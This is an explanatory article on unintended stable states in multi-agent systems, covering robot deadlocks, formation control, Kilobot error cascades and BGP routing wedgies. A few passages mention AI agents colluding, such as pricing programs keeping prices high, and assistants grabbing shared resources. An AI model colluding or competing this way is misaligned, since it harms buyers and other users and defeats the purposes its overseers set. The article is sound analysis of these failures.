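# Unintended attractors in multi-agent systems

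## Local rules, stable group states and the question of cause

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, robots, networks or AI models that share a situation and affect one another through their actions. Such a system can settle into a condition that nobody wanted, even when every member does exactly what its builder specified. For example, robots can stop in the wrong formation, pricing programs can keep prices high, and chatbots can get stuck in loops. Researchers use the term *attractor*, from the mathematics of dynamical systems, for a condition that a system settles into. An unintended attractor is one that no designer, owner or user asked for.

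### Two people at a door

Two polite people reach a narrow door at the same moment. Each follows the rule "let the other go first", so both wait and neither enters. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra addressed the same problem in machines in *Solution of a Problem in Concurrent Programming Control* (1965), which is about how several computers can take turns at something only one may do at a time. He rejected any scheme in which "After you"-"After you" blocking was possible, even if improbable.

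In this example, each person is an *agent*, something that observes part of a situation and acts on it. An agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes and remembers to what it does, here "if someone else is waiting, wait". The *environment* is everything outside the policies that shapes the outcome, including the width of the door, the payoffs, the channels for messages, the number of people and, in experiments with language models, the experimenter's prompts. The *joint state* is the state of all agents and the environment at one moment, here "A waits, B waits, the door is clear". A *trace* is the recorded sequence of observations, messages and actions. In this trace, A sees B waiting and waits, B sees A waiting and waits, and the pattern repeats.

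An *attractor* is a joint state, or a repeating set of joint states, that the system moves toward from nearby states and returns to after small disturbances. For example, if A shifts half a step forward, notices B still standing there and steps back, the two are at a standstill again. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states that end in it. Here, the basin contains all arrivals close enough together that each person finds the other waiting. If A comes ten seconds early, A is through the door before the rule applies, so that arrival is outside the basin.

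The attractor can also be a *repeating cycle*, in which both people give way, see the gap, step into it, apologise and step back, over and over. Engineers call this a livelock, and they call it a deadlock when both people stand still. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) describes deadlock as mutual yielding and livelock as repeated adjustment without progress. *Hysteresis* means that the system stays in its new state after the cause has gone. For example, a passing trolley forces both people to stop at the threshold, and they are still standing there after it has passed.

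A *saddle* is a resting state that looks stable until a disturbance in the right direction drives the system away. If the rule becomes "go if you are ahead, wait if you are behind", an exact tie still doesn't settle who goes first, and it remains a tie if both people lean forward by the same amount. But if A alone gains a centimetre, A speeds up, B slows down, and the gap widens until A is inside.

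Sinhmar and colleagues built a robot controller on this kind of instability. Each robot $i$ carries a number $z_i$, positive for "speed up" and negative for "slow down", which changes over time according to

$$\tau_z \dot z_i = -\rho_z z_i + \tanh(u_i h_i).$$

Here $h_i$ is the robot's running estimate of who will reach the contested spot first: positive if it is ahead, negative if it is behind, zero at a tie. The term $-\rho_z z_i$ pulls the decision back towards zero, $\tau_z$ sets how fast it changes, and $u_i$ is a gain that itself grows as $z_i$ moves away from zero. A slight lead raises $h_i$, which raises $z_i$, which makes the robot faster and lengthens the lead. As a collision comes nearer, this feedback overtakes the pull towards zero, and the undecided state becomes unstable. Under older controllers that also work from purely local information, the authors note, deadlocks remain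 stable. So a change of policy alone can turn an attractor into a state that the smallest asymmetry breaks. (The method adjusts speed along a fixed path. Robots that meet head-on still need a planner to find them a new route.)

### Two senses of "locally correct"

An agent is locally correct if it follows its assigned rule and passes every check applied to it alone. "Correct" can have two meanings here. An agent is correct by its rule if it executes the rule without error, and correct by its goal if it gets what it is there to get or keeps within the limits it is there to keep. Both people at the door are correct by their rule but not by their goal, since neither got into the room.

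*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes invariant goals, which are constraints that must hold at every moment, such as never colliding, from transient goals, which have an end point, such as reaching the destination. Meeting an invariant goal rules out bad events but doesn't ensure progress. The two people at the door always satisfy "never push ahead of anyone" but never achieve "enter the room", and a check that covers only the constraint will never detect the failure.

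Dijkstra worked through the software version in a longer monograph, *Cooperating sequential processes*. Two programs share a section of work that only one may perform at a time, and each has a flag that the other can read. Under one candidate rule, a program raises its own flag, waits as long as the other flag is up, does the work, and lowers its flag. Dijkstra shows that under this rule the two can never be in the section together. But if both raise their flags before either reads the other's, both wait "until eternity", even though each has followed the rule correctly.

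In Dijkstra's next attempt, each program lowers its flag and starts again when it finds the other's flag up. The pair can now escape the standstill, but with unlucky timing each program reads the other's flag only when it is up, and the two are stuck in a cycle instead. Dijkstra compares this to two people whose telephone call drops. Both redial, get the engaged tone and try again some seconds later, and after a few attempts one gets through. He rejects the scheme for machines because the two parties "might very well be identical". The solution he credits to the mathematician Th. J. Dekker adds a shared variable that records whose turn it is, which matters only when both programs try to enter at once.

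In other cases the agents are correct in both senses. Pricing programs that keep prices high earn their owners more money at the buyers' expense. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example that falls in between. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share an online service that limits requests. Each can take as much as possible for its user or hold back. If too many take as much as possible, the service throttles them and everyone waits longer. An assistant that takes as much as possible in this situation has met its goal if the goal is "get my user the largest share available", but not if it is "get my user a quick answer". Much of the disagreement about whether agents in a failed group "worked correctly" comes from how their goals are worded.

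### Who calls a state undesired

A group state is not bad just because it is stable. Drivers who all keep to the same side of the road are in a very useful attractor, and Sinhmar and colleagues want the order in which their robots pass to be stable. A state is undesired only by a standard that someone holds.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the standard explicit by sorting failures according to the agents' goals and the system's purpose. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. Colluding agents achieve their own goals, so collusion is a failure only by the standard of the people who wanted a working market.

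The same split appears in engineers' language. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) describes conversations between language-model agents that stay polite and never resolve, and classes them among "locally stable but globally suboptimal fixed points". Local stability is a property of the dynamics, so disturbing the conversation can test it. The same test cannot show whether the conversation is suboptimal, because that depends on what the operator wanted it to achieve.

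People can also disagree about the standard for calling an outcome undesired. In August 2024 the Los Angeles Times reported, in *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, that driverless taxis in a San Francisco parking lot had honked at one another at all hours for two weeks. Waymo, which runs the taxis, told CBS News that it had recently added a feature to prevent low-speed collisions, which makes a car honk if another car reverses too close to it. The company said the feature had been "working great in the city", but it had not expected so much honking in its own lots. The cars were following the rule as intended to avoid collisions, but a neighbour awake at four in the morning would still see a problem to fix. It is probably a stretch to call the honking an attractor, since on Waymo's account the trigger was a reversing car and not another horn, so the noise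 should die down whenever the cars stop manoeuvring.

### Why checking agents one at a time misses the problem

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the problem a formal shape. A designer has a global specification $\mathcal{F}^*$ in mind, a yes-or-no test of what the whole system does. The designer usually cannot derive each agent's policy straight from $\mathcal{F}^*$. Agents see only their own surroundings, and although one can simulate the result of many agents acting together, one cannot work backwards from a joint goal to the right action for each. So the designer writes a local specification $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_i$ for each agent, in practice a reward and a set of things it can observe, and treats the system as correct when all $N$ agents pass:

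$$\hat{\mathcal{F}} = \hat{\mathcal{F}}_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \hat{\mathcal{F}}_N .$$

Nothing guarantees that $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ equals $\mathcal{F}^*$. Altmann and colleagues reserve the word "emergence" for behaviour that satisfies $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ and violates $\mathcal{F}^*$. They also describe a more familiar gap, between an agent's local specification and the policy that programmers or a learning algorithm produce for it, which may meet the specification only most of the time. Testing that agent alone can reveal this familiar gap but not a difference between $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ and $\mathcal{F}^*$, because in that case every agent meets its local specification.

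Their demonstration recreates the door example on a grid. Two agents start in adjoining rooms, equally far from the single opening between them, and each has a target in the other's room. An agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target. It observes its own position and that of its nearest target, but nothing about the other agent. The researchers derived the policies separately before running the agents together, as might happen with machines from different vendors. Both agents took the shortest path, met at the opening and blocked each other until the run reached its 30-step limit. This happened both with agents that planned their routes and with agents that learned by reinforcement (trial and error guided by reward).

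In a second grid, one agent stood equally far from two coins. If it chose the coin that the other agent could reach sooner, it arrived too late, did the same with the next coin, and kept following the other agent around the board without collecting anything. Both kinds of agent showed unwanted behaviour of this sort in 15 of 20 randomly generated coin layouts.

The repairs did not change the grids. For the planners, the researchers penalized some squares more than others. For the learners in the two rooms, they added an extra target that sends one agent on a detour when the distances are equal. The learners then finished in 13 steps on average and the planners in 16.8. The grids are toy worlds, and the framework assumes that somebody knows $\mathcal{F}^*$ exactly, which the researchers concede may not hold in practice. They also did not push the blocked agents away from the opening to see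 whether they would return, so the experiment shows a lasting standstill but does not measure its basin of attraction.

Sifakis argues that engineers cannot assume a large system is free of deadlocks and livelocks even after they have shown each agent in it to be safe. He offers this as engineering judgement rather than a theorem, though Dijkstra's example of two flags already proves the point. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may reach a forbidden capability by pooling their capabilities, even when neither can reach it alone. The smallest case needs three capabilities and one rule under which two of them together unlock the third. The proof covers what a group can reach and does not address where it will settle, but it shows that certifying the parts does not in general certify the whole.

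Developers mostly build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact (Hammond and colleagues, 2025). Testing a language model alone can be misleading about how it will behave in a group. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), coordination among models can amplify individual models' biases, create a bias where the individuals had none, or overturn one that they had.

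### Policy, environment or combination

An agent's *policy*, the *environment* or the particular *combination* of agents can keep a group in a bad stable state. The policy is the cause if the agent behaves the same way with other partners and in other surroundings. The environment is the cause if the state persists when the agents are replaced, so that any reasonable policy given that layout and those payoffs ends up in the same state. The combination is the cause if each agent does well with other partners and only these agents together get stuck.

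The polite people look like a case of combination. If a pushy person replaces one of them, the pair gets through the door immediately, but if pushy people replace both, they jam in the frame. Whether politeness does harm therefore depends on whom the polite person meets. The environment also plays a part, because the same two polite people would walk through a wider door side by side. In a loose sense, both factors always matter, because changing enough of the policies or enough of the surroundings will remove any state. The question of cause is therefore meaningful only as a comparison of which changes remove the state, with everything else held fixed, and how big each change has to be.

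The line between the answers is partly a convention. Altmann and colleagues remark in a footnote that one could model the environment as another agent, and then every environmental cause would be a matter of how agents combine. In practice, it makes sense to count as environment whatever an experimenter can alter without changing any agent's policy.

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, lean towards the third answer for language models, arguing that researchers should study how the knowledge and social assumptions these models acquire in training interact with the social setting. That seems right as a research programme. But some interaction is always present, so it explains a particular result only if neither the models alone nor the setting alone would have produced it. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward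 a Science of AI Agent Societies*, accordingly ask for testbeds in which researchers can isolate causal factors.

Without such control, it is easy to misidentify the cause. In October 2026, Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* described a video of three driverless taxis from different companies, a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab, in a standoff in the street. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, placed the scene on a narrow street in Austin with parked cars on both sides. By its account, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up, went forward and backed up again, and none of the three got past. The article attributes the jam to the lack of any way for the companies' software to negotiate who goes first, which amounts to answering "combination". That may be right, but three Waymos might have jammed there too, and a video of one encounter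 can't show whether the mix of companies caused the jam.

Even a successful repair does not identify the cause. Waymo changed its cars' software to stop the honking, but the company knew of no trouble from the original software until many of the cars shared a parking lot.

Two kinds of experiment can help identify the cause of a stable group state, and the cases that follow rely on both. In a *perturbation test*, researchers force a change in a running system and observe whether and how it returns to its earlier state. In an *ablation test*, they remove or replace one component, such as a channel, a role, a training stage or an agent, and observe whether the behaviour remains. In the example of the polite people, nudging one of them half a step forward would be a perturbation, and replacing one with someone less polite would be an ablation.

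## Robots that settle in the wrong formation

Groups of robots often have to hold a shape, for example so that many small sensors can act as one large one. In distance-based formation control, a designer describes the shape as a list of distances between pairs of robots, and each robot moves to correct the distances assigned to it. Each robot measures only where its neighbours are relative to itself, so it doesn't need a map or a compass. The policy is a single formula, so a reader can run perturbation and ablation tests on it with pen and paper.

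Write $x_i$ for the position of robot $i$, $d_{ij}$ for its current distance from robot $j$, and $D_{ij}$ for the target distance. Robot $i$ moves with velocity

$$u_i = -\sum_j (d_{ij}^2 - D_{ij}^2)(x_i - x_j).$$

If robot $j$ is too far away, the first bracket is positive and robot $i$ moves towards it. If robot $j$ is too close, robot $i$ backs off. The robot adds up these corrections for all its neighbours. Park, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Distance-based Control of K4 Formation with Almost Global Convergence*, write the same rule as motion downhill on a measure of the total error, summed over all pairs with a target distance:

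$$v = \tfrac14 \sum (d_{ij}^2 - D_{ij}^2)^2.$$

When both robots in each pair correct the distance between them, $v$ never rises and the group approaches a state of rest. The robots stop in the correct shape, where $v = 0$, but they also stop wherever each robot's corrections cancel, even if $v$ is still above zero. They are following their rule exactly, because it gives each of them a velocity of zero there.

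### Three robots in a corridor

Suppose there are three robots and every target distance is 1, so the target is an equilateral triangle. Put them in a corridor so narrow that they can only move forwards or backwards. Let $x$ be the gap between the first robot and the second, and $y$ the gap between the second and the third, so that the first and third are $x+y$ apart. The rule gives

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= x(x^2-1) + (x+y)\big((x+y)^2-1\big),\\ u_2 &= -x(x^2-1) + y(y^2-1),\\ u_3 &= -y(y^2-1) - (x+y)\big((x+y)^2-1\big). \end{aligned}$$

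The gap $x$ changes at the rate $u_2 - u_1$ and the gap $y$ at the rate $u_3 - u_2$. Most terms cancel, which leaves

$$\dot x = -3x\,(x^2+xy+y^2-1), \qquad \dot y = -3y\,(x^2+xy+y^2-1).$$

So the robots stop when $s = x^2+xy+y^2$ equals 1. If $s$ is below 1, both gaps widen, and if it is above 1, both narrow, always in the same proportion. Since $\dot s = -6s(s-1)$, $s$ converges to 1 unless all three robots start at the same point.

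If the robots start with gaps of 1 and 1, two of the three distances are right and only the outer pair's is wrong, at 2. The robots then shrink both gaps to 0.577, which leaves the outer pair 1.155 apart and all three distances wrong. For each outer robot, the correction away from the middle robot, $(1-\tfrac13)\times 0.577 = 0.385$, cancels the correction towards the far one, $(\tfrac43-1)\times 1.155 = 0.385$. Robots that start with less even gaps might stop at 0.2 and 0.885 instead. The attractor is the whole curve $s=1$, so if someone pushes a robot along the corridor, the group returns to the curve but keeps the new ratio of gaps.

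For three robots on a line, the total error is $v = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12(s-1)^2$, so it cannot fall below ¼, and the robots reach that minimum. The corridor makes the triangle impossible to build under any policy.

### The same robots in an open field

Now take away the walls and leave the robots at 0.577, 0.577 and 1.155. They are still at rest, because every correction points along the line and the corrections cancel. To test the state, shift the robots sideways by small amounts $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. Small sideways shifts barely change the distances, so the brackets in the rule keep their resting values: $-\tfrac23$ for the two short gaps and $+\tfrac13$ for the long one. The sideways velocities are then

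$$\begin{aligned} \dot h_1 &= \tfrac23(h_1-h_2) - \tfrac13(h_1-h_3),\\ \dot h_2 &= \tfrac23(h_2-h_1) + \tfrac23(h_2-h_3),\\ \dot h_3 &= \tfrac23(h_3-h_2) - \tfrac13(h_3-h_1). \end{aligned}$$

The outcome depends on how far the middle robot is from the line through the other two, $b = h_2 - \tfrac12(h_1+h_3)$. The middle robot moves outwards at $\tfrac43 b$, while the midpoint of the other two moves the opposite way at $\tfrac23 b$, so $\dot b = 2b$ and $b(t) = b(0)\,e^{2t}$. An initial offset grows a hundredfold by $t = 2.3$. The growth rate is 2 at every point on the curve, even where the gaps are unequal, so the state that attracted the robots in the corridor is a saddle in the open field.

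Three robots in a plane form the intended triangle unless they start in a special arrangement, such as a perfectly straight line. Robots that leave that line also form the triangle. Song, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the local and global minimizers of the smooth stress function* that this error measure has no stable wrong shape when the number of robots is at most one more than the number of dimensions, as with three robots in a plane.

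Some wrong resting states are unavoidable even in open space. In the 2010 conference paper *Controlling Four Agent Formations*, Anderson, Yu and colleagues point out that a formation and its mirror image satisfy the same list of distances. The two have separate basins of attraction, and the border between basins normally contains resting states. For three robots, the straight-line arrangement lies on that border. A resting state on the border is no more stable than a saddle, so it does little harm.

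The two settings used the same policy and differed only in their walls. The narrowest corridor that can hold the triangle is 0.866 wide, the height of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.

### Four robots and a simulation that stopped too soon

Researchers disagreed for several years about whether a wrong shape was stable for four robots. In 2009 Krick, Broucke and Francis proved that the rule brings robots back to the correct shape from nearby starts, provided the listed distances make the shape rigid. They also simulated four robots that had to form a 1-by-2 rectangle, with all six distances between them on the list. The robots seemed to converge to a different rectangle, about 1.15 by 1.53, with their corners in the wrong order. Robots 1 and 2 were at opposite corners, 1.91 apart instead of 1. Krick, Broucke and Francis concluded that the rule does not lead to the target shape from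 every starting position.

Anderson and colleagues calculated how small disturbances grow or shrink around that wrong rectangle. Three kinds of disturbance only move or turn the whole group, so they neither grow nor shrink. Three more die out, but the remaining two grow, at rates of 1.33 and 5.33, so the wrong rectangle is a saddle. In *Controlling Rectangular Formations*, Dasgupta, Anderson and colleagues ran the simulation for longer. The robots stayed near the wrong rectangle from about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, so a run that ended at 2.5 seconds would have made it look stable. After that, tiny errors in the computer's arithmetic pushed the robots off it, and they formed the correct rectangle.

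The critics, Summers, Yu, Anderson and Dasgupta, had also made an error. Their 2009 proof that wrong four-robot shapes are unstable failed for shapes with certain acute angles. Dasgupta and the same three colleagues wrote in 2011 that the earlier paper contained "a fundamental mistake". The corrected results are narrower. The 2010 paper proves that a wrong resting shape is unstable if it is a rectangle. The 2011 paper proves that every wrong resting shape is unstable if the target is a rectangle. The 2011 result settles the example of Krick and colleagues but doesn't cover targets that are not rectangles, a question that Park and colleagues still listed as open in 2016.

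### Wrong shapes that are stable

Park and colleagues also simulated five robots with seven listed distances. The robots formed the target shape from one starting arrangement but came to rest in a wrong shape from another. On its own, this evidence has the same weakness as the four-robot simulation, since a longer run might have ended differently.

Proof came from mathematicians working on the related problem of reconstructing sensors' positions from the distances between them. They minimise the same error measure, so a stable wrong answer to their problem is also a stable wrong formation for the robots. Song and colleagues found one with 100 points in the plane and proved that it was genuine. *Sensor network localization has a benign landscape after low-dimensional relaxation* (Criscitiello, McRae and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with only seven. Five robots belong on a horizontal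 line at $-2, -1, 0, 1$ and $2$, the sixth belongs one unit above the centre, and the seventh belongs one unit below it. In the wrong formation, the seventh sits on top of the sixth. Of the 21 distances, only the one between these two robots is wrong. It should be 2 and is 0, but the rule multiplies that error by $x_6 - x_7$, which is zero, so neither robot moves.

The state is stable as long as the robots stay in the plane. If the stacked pair is pulled apart by a small distance $\delta$, the error in their own distance drives them further apart at a rate of $8\delta$. But each of them also has five correct distances to the robots on the line, and restoring those brings the pair back together, at $20\delta$ if they were pulled apart horizontally and $10\delta$ if vertically. The separation therefore shrinks at a net rate of $12\delta$ or $2\delta$. If the robots can fly and a disturbance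 lifts one of the pair slightly out of the plane, its distances to the five others do not change to first order, so nothing opposes the push of $8\delta$ and the pair separates. The extra dimension therefore turns the attractor into a saddle, as it did in the corridor.

*One Extra Dimension Suffices for the Complete-Graph Squared-Stress* (Yan and Zhao, 2026) proves that, for any target and any number of robots, no stable wrong shape exists if the robots have at least one more dimension than the target needs and every pair adjusts its distance with equal weight. Yan and Zhao also checked the proof by computer. *Doubling the dimension yields a benign landscape for the squared-stress* (Criscitiello, 2026) notes that the guarantee can fail when even a single pair is left out.

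Robots on the ground can simulate a third dimension. In a fix that Park and colleagues designed for four robots, one robot stores a number, treats it as its height and sends it to the other three. The group then moves as if it were forming a tetrahedron whose outline on the ground is the desired shape. Four robots in three dimensions have no stable wrong shape, so the group reaches the target from almost every starting arrangement.

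Stable wrong shapes seem rare when every robot can measure every other. Criscitiello and colleagues drew 50 random points in the plane and ran a standard search method from random starts. It recovered the target 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for points on a line. When they removed most of the measurements, the search often got stuck. They suspect that six robots in the plane have no stable wrong shapes for almost every target, but they have not proved it.

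### When each robot watches only some of the others

In the examples so far, both robots in a pair correct the distance between them. *Singularities and global stability of decentralized formations in the plane* (Belabbas, 2011) studies four robots with one-way sensing. Robot 1 watches robots 2 and 4, robots 2 and 4 both watch robot 3, and robot 3 watches robot 1. Each robot knows only the target distances to the robots it watches.

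Robots 2, 3 and 4 each have one distance to maintain, and all three can reach the correct distance. Robot 1 has to maintain its distances to both robot 2 and robot 4. If these three robots are in a line, robot 1's two corrections act along that line and can cancel, so it stops with both distances wrong. Robots 2 and 4 don't move to fix this because they don't measure their distance to robot 1, and the distances they do measure are correct.

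Whether this resting state attracts the group depends on the target. Belabbas studies targets close to a critical shape in which robots 1, 2 and 4 are in line. At the critical shape, the correct and wrong resting states coincide. As the target passes through this shape, they exchange stability, like the two resting points of $\dot x = x(\mu - x)$. Only $x=0$ is stable when $\mu$ is negative, and only $x=\mu$ is stable when $\mu$ is positive.

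The theorem covers a broad class of smooth control rules in which each robot reacts to the distances it measures. For any such rule that still works under small modelling errors, there is a region of target shapes for which a wrong shape is stable. In one of Belabbas's simulations, the slowest disturbance dies out at a rate of 1.6 in the wrong shape and 0.6 in the correct one, so the robots recover from disturbances faster in the wrong shape.

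Within that class, changing which robots each robot senses can solve the problem, but replacing the policy doesn't. According to Belabbas, simple rules work from almost every starting position if the sensing pattern has no loops, or if it is a single loop of three robots. So the sensing pattern, which is part of the environment, sustains the wrong state. The theorem does not cover robots that remember past measurements or send each other messages, as in the repair with the imaginary height.

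Researchers are still working on this problem. *Formation control from the generic combinatorial viewpoint* (2026) calls undesirable resting states "a fundamental challenge" for distance-based control. *Almost-Global Planar Formation Control on Any Connected Graph Without a Common Orientation* (2026) uses extra variables alongside the robots' positions and proves that in every wrong resting state that remains, some of the links between robots have collapsed.

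### Stopping with every safety constraint satisfied

Real robots can't sit on top of one another, so they usually carry a second rule that prevents collisions. This rule can create wrong resting states of its own, even for one robot and one obstacle. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, analysed a widely used controller that handles both tasks at once. At every moment it picks the velocity $u$ and an allowance $w$ that minimise $\|u\|^2 + p\,w^2$, subject to

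$$\nabla V \cdot u \le -\gamma(V) + w, \qquad \nabla h \cdot u \ge -\alpha(h).$$

The function $V$ measures how far the robot is from its goal, and $h$ is positive outside the obstacle and zero at its edge. The functions $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set how fast the robot should approach the goal and how fast it may approach the obstacle. The first condition requires the robot to make progress, but the allowance $w$ lets it fall short, with a penalty set by $p$. The second condition keeps the robot out of the obstacle and has no allowance. In Sifakis's terms, the controller guarantees the invariant goal but can relax the transient one.

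If the robot reaches a point behind the obstacle where the direction that lowers $V$ fastest leads straight into the obstacle, the safety condition blocks that direction. Moving along the obstacle's edge doesn't lower $V$ to first order, so the robot stops. Whether it stays there depends on how $V$ curves along the edge. In an example from Reis and colleagues, the goal is at the origin, $V = \tfrac12(6x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at $(0,3)$. The robot stops at the top of the disc, $(0, 4.5)$. A push that moves it along the edge by a small angle $\theta$ raises $V$ by about $3.4\,\theta^2$, so the robot slides back. They found that even a robot starting at $(4,4)$, well away from the obstacle, fails to reach the goal.

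With equal weights, $V = \tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$, the same movement lowers $V$ by about $2.3\,\theta^2$, and the robot slides round the disc and carries on. The top becomes stable once the first weight is more than three times the second. Shrinking the disc can also free the robot. With the original weights, the top stops being stable once the radius is below 0.6. Trapping therefore depends on both the goal function and the obstacle. It happens when the contours of $V$ curve more tightly than the obstacle's edge at the point where the robot touches it.

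Reis and colleagues repaired the controller by adding a third condition. As the robot nears the obstacle, the controller rotates $V$ about the goal, so the direction of progress never points straight into the edge. They proved that no resting states remain on the edge, and in their simulations every run reached the goal, including those that had got stuck before.

Robots that share a space are moving obstacles to one another. In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) describe a deadlock as a balance of forces, in which the pull towards each robot's goal cancels the push from the collision constraints. They proved that such states exist and that all of them lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the robots are as close together as the constraints allow. A robot that stops short of its goal with plenty of room on every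 side must therefore have some other problem. The difficulty of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. They also designed a decentralized procedure for escaping deadlock, proved that it leads the robots to their goals without collisions, and tested it on small wheeled robots. Their later paper, *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), identifies which controller settings, starting positions and goals invariably lead to deadlock.

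More recent work tries to prevent the deadlock from forming. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) give the controller a "yielding matrix", a table of numbers that sets how the robots give way to one another. They derive conditions on this table and on the robots' ordinary driving rule that exclude deadlocks. Dekker's solution for two programs also relied on an agreement about whose turn it is, but the yielding matrix can express degrees of preference instead of a fixed order. In these cases researchers removed the deadlock by changing only the policy, without moving the obstacles or goals.

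### A thousand robots that never settled

A group can also fail by never settling. In *Error Cascades in Collective Behavior*, Gauci, Ortiz and colleagues (2017) tested a simple counting rule on Kilobots, cheap robots 33 millimetres across that communicate by infrared. The robots stood still in a tight grid. One robot, the seed, held the value 0, and every other robot repeatedly took the lowest value it had received from its neighbours and added 1. Each robot's value should end up as the number of steps between it and the seed. In theory the robots always reach the right values, even after someone moves the seed.

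The researchers ran groups of 10, 100, 256, 504 and 1,001 robots, five times each, for 10 to 30 minutes. The groups of 10 settled as the theory predicts. With 100 robots, bursts of wrong values spread away from the seed and were then corrected. With 256 and 504, new bursts began before old ones had ended, and the group of 1,001 never reached a stable pattern. The recording probably understates the problem, because each robot showed its value as one of six repeating colours, so a value that was wrong by exactly six looked correct.

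The cause is that the rule takes the minimum of the values a robot hears from its neighbours. A correct value from another neighbour therefore usually overrides one that is too high, but a value that is too low always overrides correct ones. Errors that produce low values are rare, and occur when, for instance, a robot mistakes a distant robot for a neighbour or accepts a corrupted message. But each robot that receives the low value adds 1, as it should, and passes the result on. The robots also don't update at the same time, so one bad update can spoil two updates of the next robot, three of the one after that, and so on.

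To test this explanation, Gauci and colleagues lined up 104 Kilobots and made them produce errors on purpose. After each two-second update, each robot sent a value that was one too low with probability $1/K$. If $g$ is a robot's distance from the seed in steps, their model predicts that its value is right for a share of the time

$$P_g = \prod_{i=1}^{g-1}\left(1 - \frac{\alpha\,(i+1)}{K}\right),$$

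where $\alpha \approx 0.76$ accounts for the timing of the messages. The measurements fitted the model well at all four error rates they tried. At the lowest, $K = 4629$, a robot makes an error of its own about once in two and a half hours, and yet the formula implies that the last robot in the line is wrong nearly 60 per cent of the time.

The correct pattern was the attractor for the Kilobots, so they were not stuck in an unintended one. Smaller groups visibly returned to the pattern, but in the largest group new errors arrived before the robots had recovered from the old ones. Noise therefore kept the largest group from settling into the correct pattern, whereas tiny numerical errors had helped the four simulated robots by freeing them from a saddle. The remedy differs too. Gauci and colleagues suggest that a robot could wait for several confirmations before it accepts a lower value, which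 would stop isolated errors from spreading but slow the group's response when the seed actually moves.

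## Networks that do not recover after a fault

The counting rule that failed on a thousand Kilobots is a simple version of how networks find routes across the internet. A network picks one of the routes its neighbours offer, adds itself and passes the route on. The robots always took the lowest number, but a network's operator can rank routes by cost or contract instead of length. These rankings can give a group of networks two stable states when the operators want only one. A brief fault can push the group into the unwanted state, and repairing the fault doesn't bring it back. Servers can similarly stay overloaded for hours after a surge in demand has passed.

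### How networks choose a route

The internet joins tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems (ASes). They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes, each of which lists the networks that traffic will cross on its way to a destination. Each network chooses one route to each destination from those it has received, and advertises only that route to its neighbours.

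The ranking depends mostly on money. A customer pays its provider to carry traffic, whereas two peers usually exchange traffic for free. An operator therefore tends to rank a customer's route first, a peer's route second and a provider's route last, even if the customer's route is longer. A customer with two providers can also label its route to ask one of them to treat the link as a backup. That provider then uses the link only if it has no other route.

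*BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) showed how these ordinary preferences can combine to produce a "wedgie", the paper's term for a stable routing state that nobody intended.

### Traffic that stays on the backup link

The paper's simplest example has four networks. AS1 is a customer of AS4 through its main link and of AS2 through its backup link. AS2 is a customer of AS3, and AS3 and AS4 are peers.

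In normal operation, AS4 sends traffic for AS1 down the main link and offers this route to AS3. AS3 uses it and offers it to AS2. AS2 then has two routes to AS1, a direct link and a longer route through AS3 and AS4. It uses the longer one because the direct link carries the backup label.

Then the main link fails. AS4 withdraws its route from AS3, and AS3 withdraws it from AS2. AS2 has only the backup link left, so it uses that link and offers the route to AS3, which offers it to AS4. Every network can still reach AS1, as intended.

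When the main link returns, AS4 switches back to it and again offers the route to AS3. But AS3 now has two routes, one from its peer AS4 and one from its customer AS2, and it keeps the customer's. Since AS3 hasn't changed its route, it sends AS2 no update, and AS2 never learns that the main link is working again. Traffic from AS2 and AS3 stays on the backup link.

| Stage | AS4 reaches AS1 by | AS3 reaches AS1 by | AS2 reaches AS1 by |
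|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | main link | AS4 | AS3, then AS4 |
| Main link down | AS3, then AS2 | AS2 | backup link |
| Main link restored | main link | AS2 | backup link |
| AS1 disconnects from AS2 | main link | AS4 | AS3, then AS4 |
| AS1 reconnects to AS2 | main link | AS4 | AS3, then AS4 |

The routes after the repair differ from those before the fault, even though the same links work and every operator has the same policy. This is hysteresis, and here it depends only on the order of events. The networks can even start in the wrong state without a fault if AS1 announces its backup route before its main one.

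AS2 uses the backup link because AS3 offers it no other route, and AS3 offers no other route because it is using AS2's. Resetting the main link can't break this circular dependency. AS1 has to disconnect from AS2, even though that connection is carrying its traffic. AS2 then loses its direct route and withdraws it from AS3, which falls back on AS4's route and offers that to AS2. By the time AS1 reconnects, AS2 already has this route, which it ranks above the backup.

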